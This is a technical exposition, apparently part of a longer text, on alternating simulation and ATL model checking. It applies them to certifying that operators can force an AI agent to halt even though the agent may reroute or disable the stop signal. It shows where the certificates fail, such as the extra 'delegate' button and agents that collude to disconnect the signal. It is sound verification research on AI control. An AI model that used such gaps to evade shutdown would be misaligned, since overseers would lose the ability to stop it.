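| (R, r0) | stop | stop | work | allow | (H, h) |
| (R, r0) | stop | stop | reroute | delay | (P, p) |
| (R, r1) | wait | wait | work | either | (R, r1) |
| (R, r1) | wait | wait | restore | either | (R, r0) |
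| (R, r1) | stop | stop | work or restore | delay | (P, p) |
| (P, p) | any | any | any | any | (H, h) |
| (H, h) | any | any | any | any | (H, h) |

Every row ends in a pair that belongs to S, so S is an {op}-simulation.

The abstract model is wrong about r1 in one respect. It lets the agent choose "allow" after a stop order, which would lead straight to H, whereas a stop order at r1 always leads to p first. This doesn't break the simulation, because the agent can leave that move unused. Removing "delay" from the model would break it, because the agent's rerouting at r0 would then have no counterpart. Giving op an extra move at R that always leads to H in one step would also break it, because op has no such move at r0. The abstract model may give the agent more choices than it really has, and op fewer, but not the reverse.

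### Strategies carry over

The definition covers only a single step, but Lemma 1 of the 1998 paper extends it to whole runs. Suppose S is an A-simulation from M to N that contains (u, v). Then for every strategy F of A in M, there is a strategy F′ of A in N such that for every run in out(v, F′), some run in out(u, F) is related to it by S at every position.

The proof constructs F′ by keeping an imaginary run of M alongside the real run of N.

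- At the start, the two runs stand at u and v, which form a pair in S.
- At each step, A looks up what F prescribes for the imaginary history so far. That is the move a. A then plays the matching move a′ in N.
- The other players reply in N, and N goes to a new state. The second condition supplies a reply in M that leads to a related state, and A adds this state to the imaginary run.

Take the strategy "wait once, then stop" in the abstract model. Suppose op waits at r0 and the agent reroutes the signal. The real run is now r0, r1 and the imaginary run is R, R. The strategy's next move is stop, so op orders a stop at r1. The runs continue as r0, r1, p, h, … and R, R, P, H, …, and their labels agree at every step.

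A remark in the 1998 paper extends Lemma 1 to strategies without memory, but this needs a qualification, since F′ can need memory even if F does not. Suppose M has a state at which op can only wait, followed by one at which op can only stop, and N has a single running state at which op can do either. Op needs no memory in M, but to produce the same labels in N, it has to wait on the first visit to the running state and stop on the second. This matters for ATL*, which can require a halt at exactly the second step, but not for ATL, where strategies never need memory.

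### Formulas carry over too

By Theorem 6, N A-simulates M if and only if every formula of the A-fragment that is true in M is also true in N. The A-fragment allows no quantifier other than ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ and allows negation only on atomic propositions. The theorem holds for both ATL and ATL*.

The proof of the direction from simulation to formulas is by induction on the structure of the formula. Atomic propositions and their negations carry over because related states have the same labels, and the cases for conjunction and disjunction follow directly from the induction hypothesis. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, suppose A has a strategy at u under which every run satisfies ψ. By Lemma 1, A has a strategy at v under which every run is related, position by position, to one of those runs. By the induction hypothesis, any subformula of ψ that is true at a position in M is also true at the related position in N, so the runs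 in N satisfy ψ as well.

In the three-state model, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is true at R because op can order a stop, and ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G ¬halted is true there because op can wait forever. Both formulas belong to the {op}-fragment, so both are true at r0 and r1 in the interlocked system, without a separate check on the four-state model. The formula ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is outside the fragment because its outer quantifier is that of the empty coalition, so Theorem 6 does not cover it.

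The restriction on negation is necessary because N may give A more abilities than M does. Consider

χ = ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X(¬halted ∧ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted),

which means that op can make sure of being one step away from a forced halt, but not yet there. At r1 this is true, because a stop order always leads to p. At R it is false, because the agent may allow the halt at once. So ¬χ is true at R and false at r1, even though the pair (R, r1) belongs to an {op}-simulation. An inability in the abstract model is no evidence of an inability in the concrete one.

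### Computing the relation

The table for S checks a proposed relation. An algorithm can also find a relation, or show that none exists, using another fixed-point computation, this time on pairs of states. It starts with all pairs whose labels agree. In each round, it removes every pair that fails the second condition when next states have to form pairs still in the set. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the largest A-simulation.

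The three-state model has seven pairs to start with. The table gives the round in which each pair drops out, for the interlocked system and the unguarded one.

| Pair | Interlocked | Unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| (R, r0) | stays | round 2 |
| (R, r1) | stays | round 2 |
| (R, p) | round 1 | round 1 |
| (P, r0) | round 1 | round 1 |
| (P, r1) | round 1 | round 1 |
| (P, p) | stays | stays |
| (H, h) | stays | stays |

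The pair (R, p) drops out because op can keep the abstract system running by waiting, but p always leads to h. The pairs (P, r0) and (P, r1) drop out because P always leads to H, but op cannot force a halt at the next step from r0 or r1. For the interlocked system, the four remaining pairs are exactly S.

In the unguarded system, (R, r0) survives the first round only because (P, r1) is still in the set when the algorithm checks it. In the second round, op's move stop at R leads to H or P. If op answers with stop at r0, the agent reroutes and the next state is r1, which no longer has a pair with P and never had one with H. If op answers with wait, the next state is r0 or r1, and r1 fails for the same reason. So the unguarded system does not {op}-simulate the abstract model. Ordinary simulation does not detect this failure. The set {(R, r0), (P, r0), (H, h)} is an ordinary simulation from the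 abstract model to the unguarded system, because a single edge from r0 to h is enough to match the step from P to H.

Alur and colleagues prove that deciding whether an alternating simulation exists between two models is PTIME-complete, even if one of the models is fixed. Their algorithm runs for at most as many rounds as there are pairs of states, and each check takes polynomial time. Chatterjee and colleagues put its running time at O((n · m)²), where n is the number of states and m is the size of the transition relation. They reduce this to O(m²), which lowers the bound by a factor of a million for models with a thousand states. Their method turns the four-step game into one on a graph whose positions record the set of states that can follow a move instead of the move itself. Deciding whether a player can reach a given target in such a game takes linear time. They also give an iterative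 version that takes the same time but uses less memory.

Even so, checking one ATL formula on the concrete model takes time linear in m, which is usually far less than m², so there is little point in computing the relation from scratch to avoid a single check. The relation saves work when many formulas need checking, or when the abstract model's construction already guarantees that the simulation exists.

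Chatterjee and colleagues also extend alternating simulation to models with a fairness condition, where a run is fair if it visits certain states infinitely often. Their version requires that whenever a run in M is fair, the matching run in N is also fair. This suits claims that A can bring about fair runs. A claim by an operator who depends on a fair scheduler assumes fairness instead of enforcing it, so it carries over only if whenever a run in N is fair, the matching run in M is also fair.

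### What a failed match yields

The converse half of Theorem 6 is that if N does not A-simulate M, some formula of the A-fragment is true in M and false in N. The 1998 paper only sketches the argument, in which the antagonist wins the game within a fixed number of rounds and the winning strategy translates into a formula with nested ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X. For finite models, one can construct the formula from the rounds of the algorithm.

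Suppose the algorithm removes the pair (u, v), or never includes it. If the labels of u and v differ, a proposition or its negation is true at u and false at v. Otherwise, some move a of A at u has no match at v. Let u₁, …, uₖ be the states that can follow a. For each uᵢ, collect the states of N with which uᵢ no longer forms a pair. Each of these pairs dropped out earlier, so for each there is already a formula that is true at uᵢ and false at the state of N. Let χᵢ be the conjunction of these formulas. Then

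⟨⟨A⟩⟩X(χ₁ ∨ … ∨ χₖ)

is true at u, because A can play a. It is false at v, because whatever A plays there, the others have a reply that leads to a state paired with none of the uᵢ, and at that state every χᵢ is false.

For the pair (R, r0) in the unguarded system, the move without a match is stop, and the states that can follow it are H and P. The label "halted" separates H from every running state. The formula ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted separates P from r0 and r1. After simplification, the construction gives

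⟨⟨op⟩⟩X(halted ∨ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted),

"op can force a halt within two steps" is true at R and false at r0 in the unguarded system. The formula has two nested quantifiers because the pair dropped out in round 2. Zhang and Pang give a similar construction for games in which moves have random effects. For each state and each depth n, they define a formula that describes what a player can enforce from that state in n steps, and they show that some depth is sufficient for finite models.

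A distinguishing formula need not be the one an engineer cares about. Suppose a third stop mechanism always works but takes three steps, because a stop order passes through two pending states before the agent halts. This system does not {op}-simulate the three-state model either, and the same formula distinguishes them, because op cannot force a halt within two steps. But ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is still true of the system. A successful simulation carries over every claim in the fragment, but after a failed one the engineer has to check the distinguishing formula to learn whether the mechanism is broken or only slower than the abstract model.

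### A weaker relation: comparing whole strategies

Alur and colleagues define a second relation, alternating trace containment, which compares complete strategies instead of single moves. The trace of a run is its sequence of labels. The relation holds if, for every strategy of A in M, A has a strategy in N that allows only traces that the first strategy also allows. By Theorem 7, this is the case exactly when every formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ that is true in M is also true in N, where ψ is an LTL formula and so contains no further quantifiers. The simple halting claim ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted has this form.

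Alternating simulation implies alternating trace containment, but the converse fails. An example that Demangeon and colleagues adapt from earlier work on games shows why. It has two players, and each play ends in red, green or blue.

- In one system, the opponent moves first and either ends the play in red or lets the player choose between green and blue.
- In the other, the player moves first and chooses one of two branches. The opponent then picks red or green on one branch, and red or blue on the other.

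In both systems, the player can enforce "red or green" and can enforce "red or blue", and nothing stronger. Trace containment therefore holds in both directions. But only in the system where the opponent moves first can the player put off the choice between green and blue until the opponent has moved. The formula

⟨⟨player⟩⟩X(⟨⟨player⟩⟩X red ∨ (⟨⟨player⟩⟩X green ∧ ⟨⟨player⟩⟩X blue))

is true there and false in the other system, so by Theorem 6 there is no alternating simulation from the former to the latter.

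The weaker relation is much harder to check. Alur and colleagues represent the traces that a strategy allows as a tree, construct automata that accept these trees, and compare the automata. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. An abstract on one author's web page says 2EXPTIME-complete instead, but the published abstract of *Alternating refinement relations* agrees with the theorem in the paper. The lower-bound proof does start from a 2EXPTIME-complete model-checking problem, but it translates that problem into structures exponentially larger than the original formula, so the bound is only singly exponential in the size of the structures. In practice, alternating simulation can therefore serve as a faster sufficient test even for claims that need only trace containment.

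Demangeon and colleagues approach the two relations by asking when one system is at least as good as another for a player, and they give two answers. Under the *enforcing* preorder, system L is below L′ if the player can enforce in L′ every specification it can enforce in L, where a specification is a set of infinite sequences of observations. If labels have to agree exactly, this preorder is the same as alternating trace containment, because the set of traces that a strategy allows is itself a specification.

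The *contextual* preorder adapts an idea from programming languages. One program is below another if, in every surrounding program, everything observable of the first is also observable of the second. Transition systems have no surrounding program, so Demangeon and colleagues use strategies instead. A strategy for L cannot run directly on L′, so they add a choice correspondence, in which one function translates the player's moves from L to L′ and another translates the opponent's choices from L′ back to L. Both functions may depend on the history so far, but not on later moves. L is below L′ if some choice correspondence makes the observations agree for every pair of strategies.

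The contextual preorder coincides with alternating simulation, and both are strictly stronger than the enforcing preorder. The two translations correspond to steps 2 and 4 of the game, where the protagonist answers one move at a time. Under the enforcing preorder, the player may see the whole strategy in L before choosing one in L′, which is why the red, green and blue systems are equivalent under that preorder.

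Alternating simulation also has critics in software testing. In *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement*, Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019) compared it with the relations that testers use to decide whether a program conforms to a model. They object that alternating simulation can separate systems that no realistic outside test could distinguish. In one of their examples, a drinks machine that chooses coffee or tea at the moment the customer presses the button fails to simulate one that chooses afterwards, though the customer sees the same behaviour either way. They don't recommend alternating trace containment either, calling it "not a sensible notion of trace containment" for such machines, partly because the environment's strategy may depend on internal states that an outside tester cannot see. For deterministic models, all the relations they compare coincide.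 Their criticism matters to a regulator who has only the finished product to test. An engineer who has both models can check the simulation directly, and the relation's strictness then causes at most some false alarms.

### A stronger relation: alternating bisimulation

An A-bisimulation is a single relation that meets the matching condition in both directions, so for every pair (u, v), each move of A at u has a match at v and each move of A at v has a match at u. Checking for one is again PTIME-complete. Bisimilar states agree on all formulas whose quantifiers are all ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, even if negation appears in front of a quantifier.

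Having one simulation in each direction is not enough, and the stop signal shows why. The set {(r0, R), (p, P), (h, H)} is an {op}-simulation from the interlocked system back to the abstract model. When op waits at r0, the protagonist chooses the agent's reply in the interlocked system, and can always choose work, so r1 never comes up. With S in the other direction, R and r0 satisfy exactly the same formulas of the {op}-fragment. But no {op}-bisimulation contains (R, r0). It would also have to contain (R, r1), since the agent may reroute while op waits, and op's stop order at r1 has no match at R. A formula with a negated quantifier shows the difference:

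⟨⟨op⟩⟩X(¬halted ∧ ¬χ),

where χ is the formula from above that is true at r1 and false at R and r0. At R, op can make this true by waiting. At r0, op cannot, because the agent may respond by moving to r1.

Any model that is {op}-bisimilar to the interlocked system must have separate states for r0 and r1, so it needs at least four states and is no smaller than the system itself. The three-state model is smaller because it preserves only what op can enforce.

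## Which claims about halting survive abstraction, and which do not?

"Operators can always force a halt" has one strategic quantifier inside another. Written in full, ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted.

The outer quantifier belongs to the empty coalition, so the formula is outside the {op}-fragment and Theorem 6 does not apply. The three-state model satisfies the formula, since op can force a halt from R, P and H. The interlocked system also satisfies it, but a small addition to the system makes the formula false while preserving the simulation.

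### An extra button on the console

Suppose op has a third move at r0, "delegate", which hands the stop signal to an automated supervisor that never uses it. This adds one state, d, where the agent is running and stop orders have no effect.

| State | op | agent | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | delegate | any | d |
| d | any | any | d |

All other rows of the interlocked system are unchanged. The set S = {(R, r0), (R, r1), (P, p), (H, h)} is still an {op}-simulation from the three-state model to the new system. The definition requires a match for each move that op has in the abstract model. Those moves are wait and stop, and both are still available at r0 and r1. Op's additional moves in the concrete system need not match anything, so d appears in no pair.

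The claim ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted carries over to r0 and is true there, because op can still order a stop. But ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is now false at r0, because on the run r0, d, d, … op permanently loses this ability after one step. The "always" claim is therefore true in the abstract model and false in the concrete one, although the {op}-simulation between them is correct. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, by de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, states more generally that alternating simulation is unsound for properties with existential path quantifiers and, in general, for arbitrarily nested path and strategy quantifiers.

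Only a move by op can cause this failure. If the agent had a move that led from r0 to d while op waited, no {op}-simulation would exist. When op waits, the abstract model stays at R, and R cannot be paired with d because a stop order does nothing in d. An {op}-simulation must account for every reply the agent could make, but only for those moves of op that serve as matches. A software update that adds a feature to the operator's console can therefore falsify the "always" claim and still pass the simulation check.

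### One relation for both quantifiers

The repair is to require a single relation S that is both an ∅-simulation and an {op}-simulation from the abstract model M to the concrete model N. For the empty coalition, the matching condition reduces to ordinary simulation from N to M. Every pair (u, v) in S then has to meet three conditions:

1. The same propositions are true at u and v.
2. Every move of op at u has a matching move of op at v, as in the definition of an {op}-simulation.
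3. For every step from v to some v′ in N, there is a step from u to some u′ in M with (u′, v′) in S.

Condition 2 ensures that op has every power in the concrete model that it has in the abstract one. Condition 3 ensures that the abstract model covers everything that can happen in the concrete one, including op's own mistakes.

We can derive from the 1998 proof that such a relation preserves ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, but the paper does not state this as a theorem. The derivation applies Lemma 1 once for each quantifier. The lemma carries strategies from M to N. Suppose the formula is true at u and (u, v) is in S.

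1. Take any run v₀, v₁, v₂, … of N that starts at v. The empty coalition has only one strategy, which is to do nothing, so Lemma 1 for ∅ supplies a run u₀, u₁, u₂, … of M from u with every pair (uᵢ, vᵢ) in S.
2. The formula is true at u, so op can force a halt from each uᵢ.
3. Pick any position i. Since (uᵢ, vᵢ) is in S and S is also an {op}-simulation, Lemma 1 for op turns op's strategy at uᵢ into a strategy at vᵢ. Every run under the new strategy has the same labels as some run under the old one, so it reaches a halt.
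4. The run and the position were arbitrary, so op can force a halt from every state that a run from v can reach.

The same induction works for any list of coalitions, and for ATL* as well as ATL, if the same relation is a simulation for every coalition on the list and negation applies only to atomic propositions.

Two separate relations would not be enough, because step 3 reuses the pair from step 1. In the system with the delegate button, for example, adding (R, d) to S gives an ∅-simulation, since the abstract step from R to R matches both the step from r0 to d and the loop at d. S itself is an {op}-simulation. Both relations contain (R, r0), so the system passes each test separately. But the first relation pairs d with R and S does not, so the argument fails at d.

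The algorithm from the previous section finds the largest joint relation if it removes every pair that fails condition 2 or 3 in each round. For the system with the delegate button, nine pairs have matching labels at the start.

- Round 1 removes (R, p), (P, r0), (P, r1) and (P, d).
- Round 2 removes (R, d), because a stop order at R leads to H or P and d no longer has a pair with either.
- Round 3 removes (R, r0), because nothing now matches the step from r0 to d.
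- Round 4 removes (R, r1), because r1 can lead back to r0.

Only (P, p) and (H, h) are left, so the abstract model is still reliable once a stop is pending. As with a single simulation, the order of removal yields a formula that separates the two models:

∀X ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X(halted ∨ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted).

It means that after any next step, op can force a halt within two further steps. This is true at R and false at r0.

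For the original interlocked system, S already meets condition 3. The system has nine steps, and the abstract model has a counterpart for each:

| Steps in the interlocked system | Step in the three-state model |
|---|---|
| r0 to r0, r0 to r1, r1 to r0, r1 to r1 | R to R |
| r0 to p, r1 to p | R to P |
| r0 to h | R to H |
| p to h | P to H |
| h to h | H to H |

S is therefore both an ∅-simulation and an {op}-simulation, and ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted carries over from R to r0 and r1.

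An engineer can also repair the system instead of the model, by removing the delegate button from the console. More generally, suppose each concrete state has only one abstract partner, and the engineer disables every move of op that the {op}-simulation never uses as a match. Every remaining step then belongs to a move that matches some move of op in the abstract model, so the same relation also meets condition 3. However, op loses moves that may be useful for something else.

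Others have combined conditions in similar ways. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) uses a "combined simulation" for two-player games and derives both a simulation abstraction and an alternating-simulation abstraction from the same partition of the states. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga define a two-way version in the appendix to *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*. They call a relation a full bisimulation if it is a C-bisimulation for every coalition C, and they prove that it preserves every ATL formula, with negation anywhere. The joint simulation requires much less, since it runs in one direction and involves only two coalitions. The three-state model would fail the test for full bisimulation.

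### A weaker kind of "always"

One could object that the delegate button is op's own responsibility. An operator who never presses it never loses the ability to force a halt. The formula for this reading is

⟨⟨op⟩⟩G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted,

Both quantifiers in "op can act so that op always remains able to force a halt" belong to op, so an {op}-simulation is enough to preserve the formula. It is true at r0 even with the delegate button, because op can wait forever and the system then never leaves r0 and r1.

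The choice between the two formulas depends on whose mistakes the requirement should cover. If ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted holds, an operator who takes over from a careless colleague can still force a halt. ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted guarantees this only if everyone at the console has followed a suitable strategy so far. The second formula may be acceptable if pressing "delegate" requires two signatures and a key, but it is a poor reading of a rule meant to protect people from a system whose operators are tired or badly trained.

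The weaker formula can also be true when the player would lose the ability by using it. Ågotnes and colleagues describe a player who wants access to a shared resource and, at the first state, can either stay put or take it. Taking it gives the player control for one step, after which the player can never get control again. Let p mean that the player controls the resource. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is true at the first state, because the player can stay there forever and could take the resource at any time. If p means "paused", the same model describes a pause button that works only once.

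The formula is true because ATL lets a player switch strategies at each nested quantifier. Ågotnes and colleagues define a variant in which players stay bound by the strategies they commit to, and there the formula is false at the first state. This reading may suit an operator who has installed a fixed control program, but it is harder to combine with abstraction. In their example, player 2 can lead the game to either of two states with the same labels and options. Player 1 can commit to a different move at each state, so player 2's choice of state decides whether p comes true. A smaller model merges the two states, so player 1 has to commit to one move for both cases and player 2 loses that influence. The two models are bisimilar, so no ATL formula can distinguish them, but a formula with binding commitments does.

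### What the agent cannot prevent

The claim that the agent cannot prevent a halt, ⟦agent⟧F halted, is short for

¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬halted.

A negated claim needs a simulation in the opposite direction. If the agent lacks a strategy in the abstract model, the engineer can conclude that it lacks one in the concrete system only if the engineer knows that any strategy the agent has in the concrete system would also exist in the abstract model. This requires an {agent}-simulation from the concrete system to the abstract model.

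For the interlocked system, the inverse of S is such a relation. The table shows the agent's moves at the two running states. In the interlocked system, Op answers each of these with the move of the same name.

| Pair | agent, interlocked | agent, abstract | Next pair if op waits | Next pair if op stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (r0, R) | work | allow | (r0, R) | (h, H) |
| (r0, R) | reroute | delay | (r1, R) | (p, P) |
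| (r1, R) | work | delay | (r1, R) | (p, P) |
| (r1, R) | restore | delay | (r0, R) | (p, P) |

At p and h, every move leads to h in the interlocked system and to H in the abstract model. At R, the agent cannot prevent a halt, since neither allow nor delay prevents one against a stop order. The agent therefore cannot prevent a halt at r0 or r1 either.

The extra check was unnecessary in this example because ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted had already carried over, and it implies that the agent cannot prevent a halt. A separate {agent}-simulation is useful when op cannot force a halt and the engineer wants to establish the weaker claim that the agent cannot prevent one.

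### When a halt merely remains possible

The weakest stopping requirement, that a halt always remains possible (∀G ∃F halted), is also the hardest to carry over.

In ATL, the formula is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨op, agent⟩⟩F halted. By the same derivation as before, it carries over if a single relation is both an ∅-simulation and an {op, agent}-simulation. Since one coalition is empty and the other contains every player, such a relation is an ordinary bisimulation, so every step in either model must have a matching step in the other.

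No bisimulation relates R to r0 or r1. R cannot be paired with r1, because R has a step to H and r1 has no step to h. R cannot be paired with r0 either, because r0 can lead to r1, which no abstract state can match. The stronger claim ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted carries over from the three-state model, and it implies the weaker claim that a halt always remains possible. The practical way to establish the weaker claim is therefore to carry over the stronger one first.

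The strong claim is easier to transfer. When op orders a stop at R, the agent's choice between allow and delay decides whether the next state is H or P. A strategy that forces a halt has to work in both cases, so it still works if one of them never occurs in the concrete system. A claim that a halt is possible, however, may depend on the step to H alone, which does not exist at r1.

When the strong claim is false for a system, proving the weak one requires a more informative abstract model. De Alfaro and colleagues describe models with two kinds of transition, an idea from earlier work on modal transition systems. An abstract state t₁ typically has a *may*-transition to t₂ if at least one of the concrete states it represents has a step to a state represented by t₂. It has a *must*-transition to t₂ if all of them do. Universal claims have to hold along all may-transitions, and existential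 claims can use only must-transitions.

In the three-state model, the step from R to H is only a may-transition, because r0 has a matching concrete step and r1 does not. All other steps are must-transitions. Must-transitions lead from R to P and then to H, so a halt is possible from every abstract state without using the may-transition. With the transitions marked this way, the three-state model establishes ∀G ∃F halted for the interlocked system.

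De Alfaro and colleagues extend the idea to games. Their refinement relation treats the players symmetrically and preserves every player's winning strategies, so both positive and negative claims carry over, even with nested quantifiers. But claims that the abstract model cannot settle get a third truth value, "unknown". The method covers turn-based games, and they say it does not apply directly to games with simultaneous moves, such as the stop signal.

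### Claims and the relations that carry them over

Each relation in the table is enough to transfer the claim from the abstract model to the concrete system. The direction is that of the simulation. The last column shows whether the relation holds between the three-state model and the original interlocked system.

| Claim | Formula | Relation | Direction | Exists here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Op can force a halt | ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted | {op}-simulation | abstract to concrete | yes |
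| Op can keep the ability to force a halt | ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted | {op}-simulation | abstract to concrete | yes |
| Op can always force a halt | ∀G ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted | one relation that is an ∅-simulation and an {op}-simulation | abstract to concrete | yes |
| Every run halts | ∀F halted | ∅-simulation | abstract to concrete | yes, but the claim is false in both models |
| The agent cannot prevent a halt | ⟦agent⟧F halted | {agent}-simulation | concrete to abstract | yes |
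| At no reachable state can the agent prevent a halt | ∀G ⟦agent⟧F halted | one relation that is an ∅-simulation and, read backwards, an {agent}-simulation | ∅: abstract to concrete; agent: concrete to abstract | yes |
| A halt is possible | ∃F halted | {op, agent}-simulation | abstract to concrete | for r0, not for r1 |
| A halt always remains possible | ∀G ∃F halted | one relation that is an ∅-simulation and an {op, agent}-simulation | abstract to concrete | no |

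A missing relation does not show that a claim is false. The last claim is true of the interlocked system, and the claim before it is true of that system at r1.

### Two operators

Many organisations would not leave a stop button to one person. With two operators, op1 and op2, a certificate has to specify whether it covers each of them alone or only both together. Alur and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 of the 1998 paper that neither kind of certificate can replace the other, and that neither settles what the opponents can do. For two models M and N and coalitions A and B:

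- An A-simulation from M to N does not imply a B-simulation from M to N for a smaller coalition B contained in A.
- An A-simulation and a B-simulation from M to N do not together imply an (A ∪ B)-simulation.
- An A-simulation from M to N does not imply a simulation from N to M for the players outside A.

Simple stop mechanisms illustrate all three.

**The operators' joint ability to halt the agent can survive abstraction when their individual abilities do not.** In the abstract model, a stop order from either operator halts the agent. In the concrete system, the agent halts only if both give the order at the same step. There is an {op1, op2}-simulation from the abstract model to the concrete system, so whenever the pair can force a halt in the abstract model, they can also do so in the concrete system, by both ordering a stop. But either operator alone can force a halt only in the abstract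 model. A certificate for the pair is therefore no evidence that one operator can stop the agent when the other is unavailable or under pressure not to give the order.

*Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL* (Guelev 2014) studies how one player's powers can be divided among several. Guelev replaces a player i with a group of new players and adds a function that translates each joint move of the group into a move of i. Every move of i must be the translation of some joint move, so the group as a whole can do exactly what i could do, though its members may be able to do much less. If i can enforce an outcome that is not already inevitable, i's powers can always be divided so that no smaller part of the group can enforce it. They can also be divided so that any majority can. If a model has a single player called "op" but the real console has two keys, a claim about what op can enforce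 may therefore be true of the two keyholders together but false of either one alone.

**Simulations for each operator alone do not preserve what both can force together.** Suppose that in the abstract model both operators must give the order to halt the agent, while in the concrete system the stop signal is disconnected, so no order has any effect. In the abstract model, the agent may keep running whatever op1 does, because op2 may wait. In the concrete system, the agent always keeps running, which is one of the outcomes the abstract model allows. There is therefore an {op1}-simulation from the abstract model to the concrete system, and by the same argument an {op2}-simulation. Yet the operators can together force a halt in the abstract model and not in the concrete system. Both individual checks succeed because neither operator could force a halt alone in the abstract model, so there was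 no such ability to preserve. The example does not depend on the agent's choices, so the result holds even when the two operators are the only players.

**In the concrete system, the operators keep the abilities they have in the abstract model, but the agent gains one.** Suppose each operator has a separate line to the agent, and orders sent on both lines at once jam each other. At each step, the agent shuts one line. In the abstract model, it has to choose without knowing which line carries an order. In the concrete system, it has one move that shuts whichever line is in use and another that leaves that line open. In both models, an order on a single line may or may not lead to a halt, and jammed orders or silence never do, so there is an {op1, op2}-simulation from the abstract model to the concrete system. But the agent can prevent a halt forever in the concrete system by always shutting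 the line in use. It cannot do this in the abstract model, so there is no {agent}-simulation from the concrete system to the abstract model.

The cause is the order of the four choices in the matching condition, as Alur and colleagues point out. Let a and b be the moves of the operators and the agent in the abstract model, and a′ and b′ their moves in the concrete system. The two relations have the quantifier patterns

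- {op1, op2}-simulation from abstract to concrete: ∀a ∃a′ ∀b′ ∃b
- {agent}-simulation from concrete to abstract: ∀b′ ∃b ∀a ∃a′

In the first pattern, the choice of b may depend on a, and so on which line the operators use, whereas in the second, b must come before a. With a single operator, the stop signal meets both conditions because the agent's matching move at R is the same whether op waits or stops.

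In turn-based models the two conditions are equivalent. Only one side has a real choice at each state, so at most two of the four quantifiers matter for any pair of states, and reordering the four does not affect the result. An {op1, op2}-simulation then yields an {agent}-simulation in the other direction. Alur and colleagues note that this equivalence also holds in models that are not turn-based if A contains every player or none.

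"Either operator can always force a halt" is the formula

∀G (⟨⟨op1⟩⟩F halted ∧ ⟨⟨op2⟩⟩F halted).

To carry the formula over, a single relation has to be a simulation for ∅, for {op1} and for {op2}. An {op1, op2}-simulation would not help, because the formula has no quantifier for that pair.

In a system with several AI agents, checking each agent separately can miss what they are able to do together. For a requirement φ that should always hold, such as "the stop signal is connected", Alur and colleagues observe in the 2002 paper that the formula ⟦a⟧G φ means only that component a cannot violate φ on its own. If φ holds on every run, each component satisfies this formula, but the converse fails because two agents may be able to disconnect the signal by acting together even if neither can do so alone. A certificate that "no agent can prevent a halt" therefore has to name the coalition of all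 the agents. The claim ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted needs no such addition, because it already covers anything the other players do together.

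## How is a trustworthy abstract model built?

In the unguarded system, r0 and r1 differ only in whether the stop signal is connected. Leaving this fact out of the model merges them into one state, R. If op waits at R, the system stays there. If op orders a stop, the next state is H when the signal was connected and the agent kept working, and R otherwise. The model no longer contains enough information to determine the next state, so some player has to choose it.

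If op decides whether a stop order leads to H or R, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is true at R, because op can order a stop and pick H. But the claim is false at r0 and r1, so the engineer would certify a halt that op cannot force. If the agent decides, it can answer every stop order with R, so the merged model correctly fails to prove the claim.

Henzinger, Majumdar and colleagues (2000) give the general rule in *Abstract interpretation of game properties* that a sound abstraction must restrict what the component can do and extend what its environment can do. If the weakened component wins against the strengthened environment, the original component wins against the original environment.

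To apply the rule to merged states, write α(q) for the abstract state that stands for the concrete state q, and merge only states with the same labels. At an abstract state t:

- Op has a move m only if m is available at every concrete state merged into t.
- The agent chooses a concrete state q merged into t, and a move b that it has at q.
- The next state is α(δ(q, m, b)).

The agent therefore controls both its own behaviour and whatever the model leaves out. The table shows the rule applied to R in both systems. If op waits, the next state is always R.

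| State the agent chooses | Agent's move there | Op stops, interlocked | Op stops, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | work | H | H |
| r0 | reroute | P | R |
| r1 | work | P | R |
| r1 | restore | P | R |

In the interlocked system, the last three rows have the same effect, so the agent has only two different moves at R, "allow" and "delay". This gives the three-state model from the earlier sections.

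A model built by this rule needs no separate simulation check, because the pairs (α(q), q) always form an {op}-simulation from the abstract model to the concrete one. If op plays a move m in the abstract model, it can play the same m in the concrete one. Whatever move b the agent then plays at q, it could have chosen q and b in the abstract model, which leads to the abstract state paired with the concrete next state. By Theorem 6, every claim in the {op}-fragment therefore carries over to the concrete model.

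### Approximating the predecessors

Henzinger and colleagues apply the rule to the model-checking algorithm itself. Abstract interpretation is a general theory of running an analysis on approximate values in such a way that its conclusions remain valid. The ATL algorithm consults the system's transitions only when it computes predecessors, so a safe approximation of Pre is enough. For a set T of abstract states, let γ(T) be the set of all concrete states they stand for. One safe choice is

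t ∈ Pre′(op, T) if and only if every q merged into t lies in Pre(op, γ(T)).

When Pre′ replaces Pre, the loop that computes ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted adds an abstract state only if op can force a halt from every concrete state which that abstract state represents.

Henzinger and colleagues prove soundness and completeness conditions for such approximations. Their results cover the alternating-time μ-calculus, a logic that can express everything ATL can and represents the loops directly as fixed-point formulas. They also show how to derive an approximation from the text of a program without first listing its states. They tested the method on a protocol converter and on a wireless protocol from the Berkeley Wireless Research Center, where it helped uncover a subtle bug.

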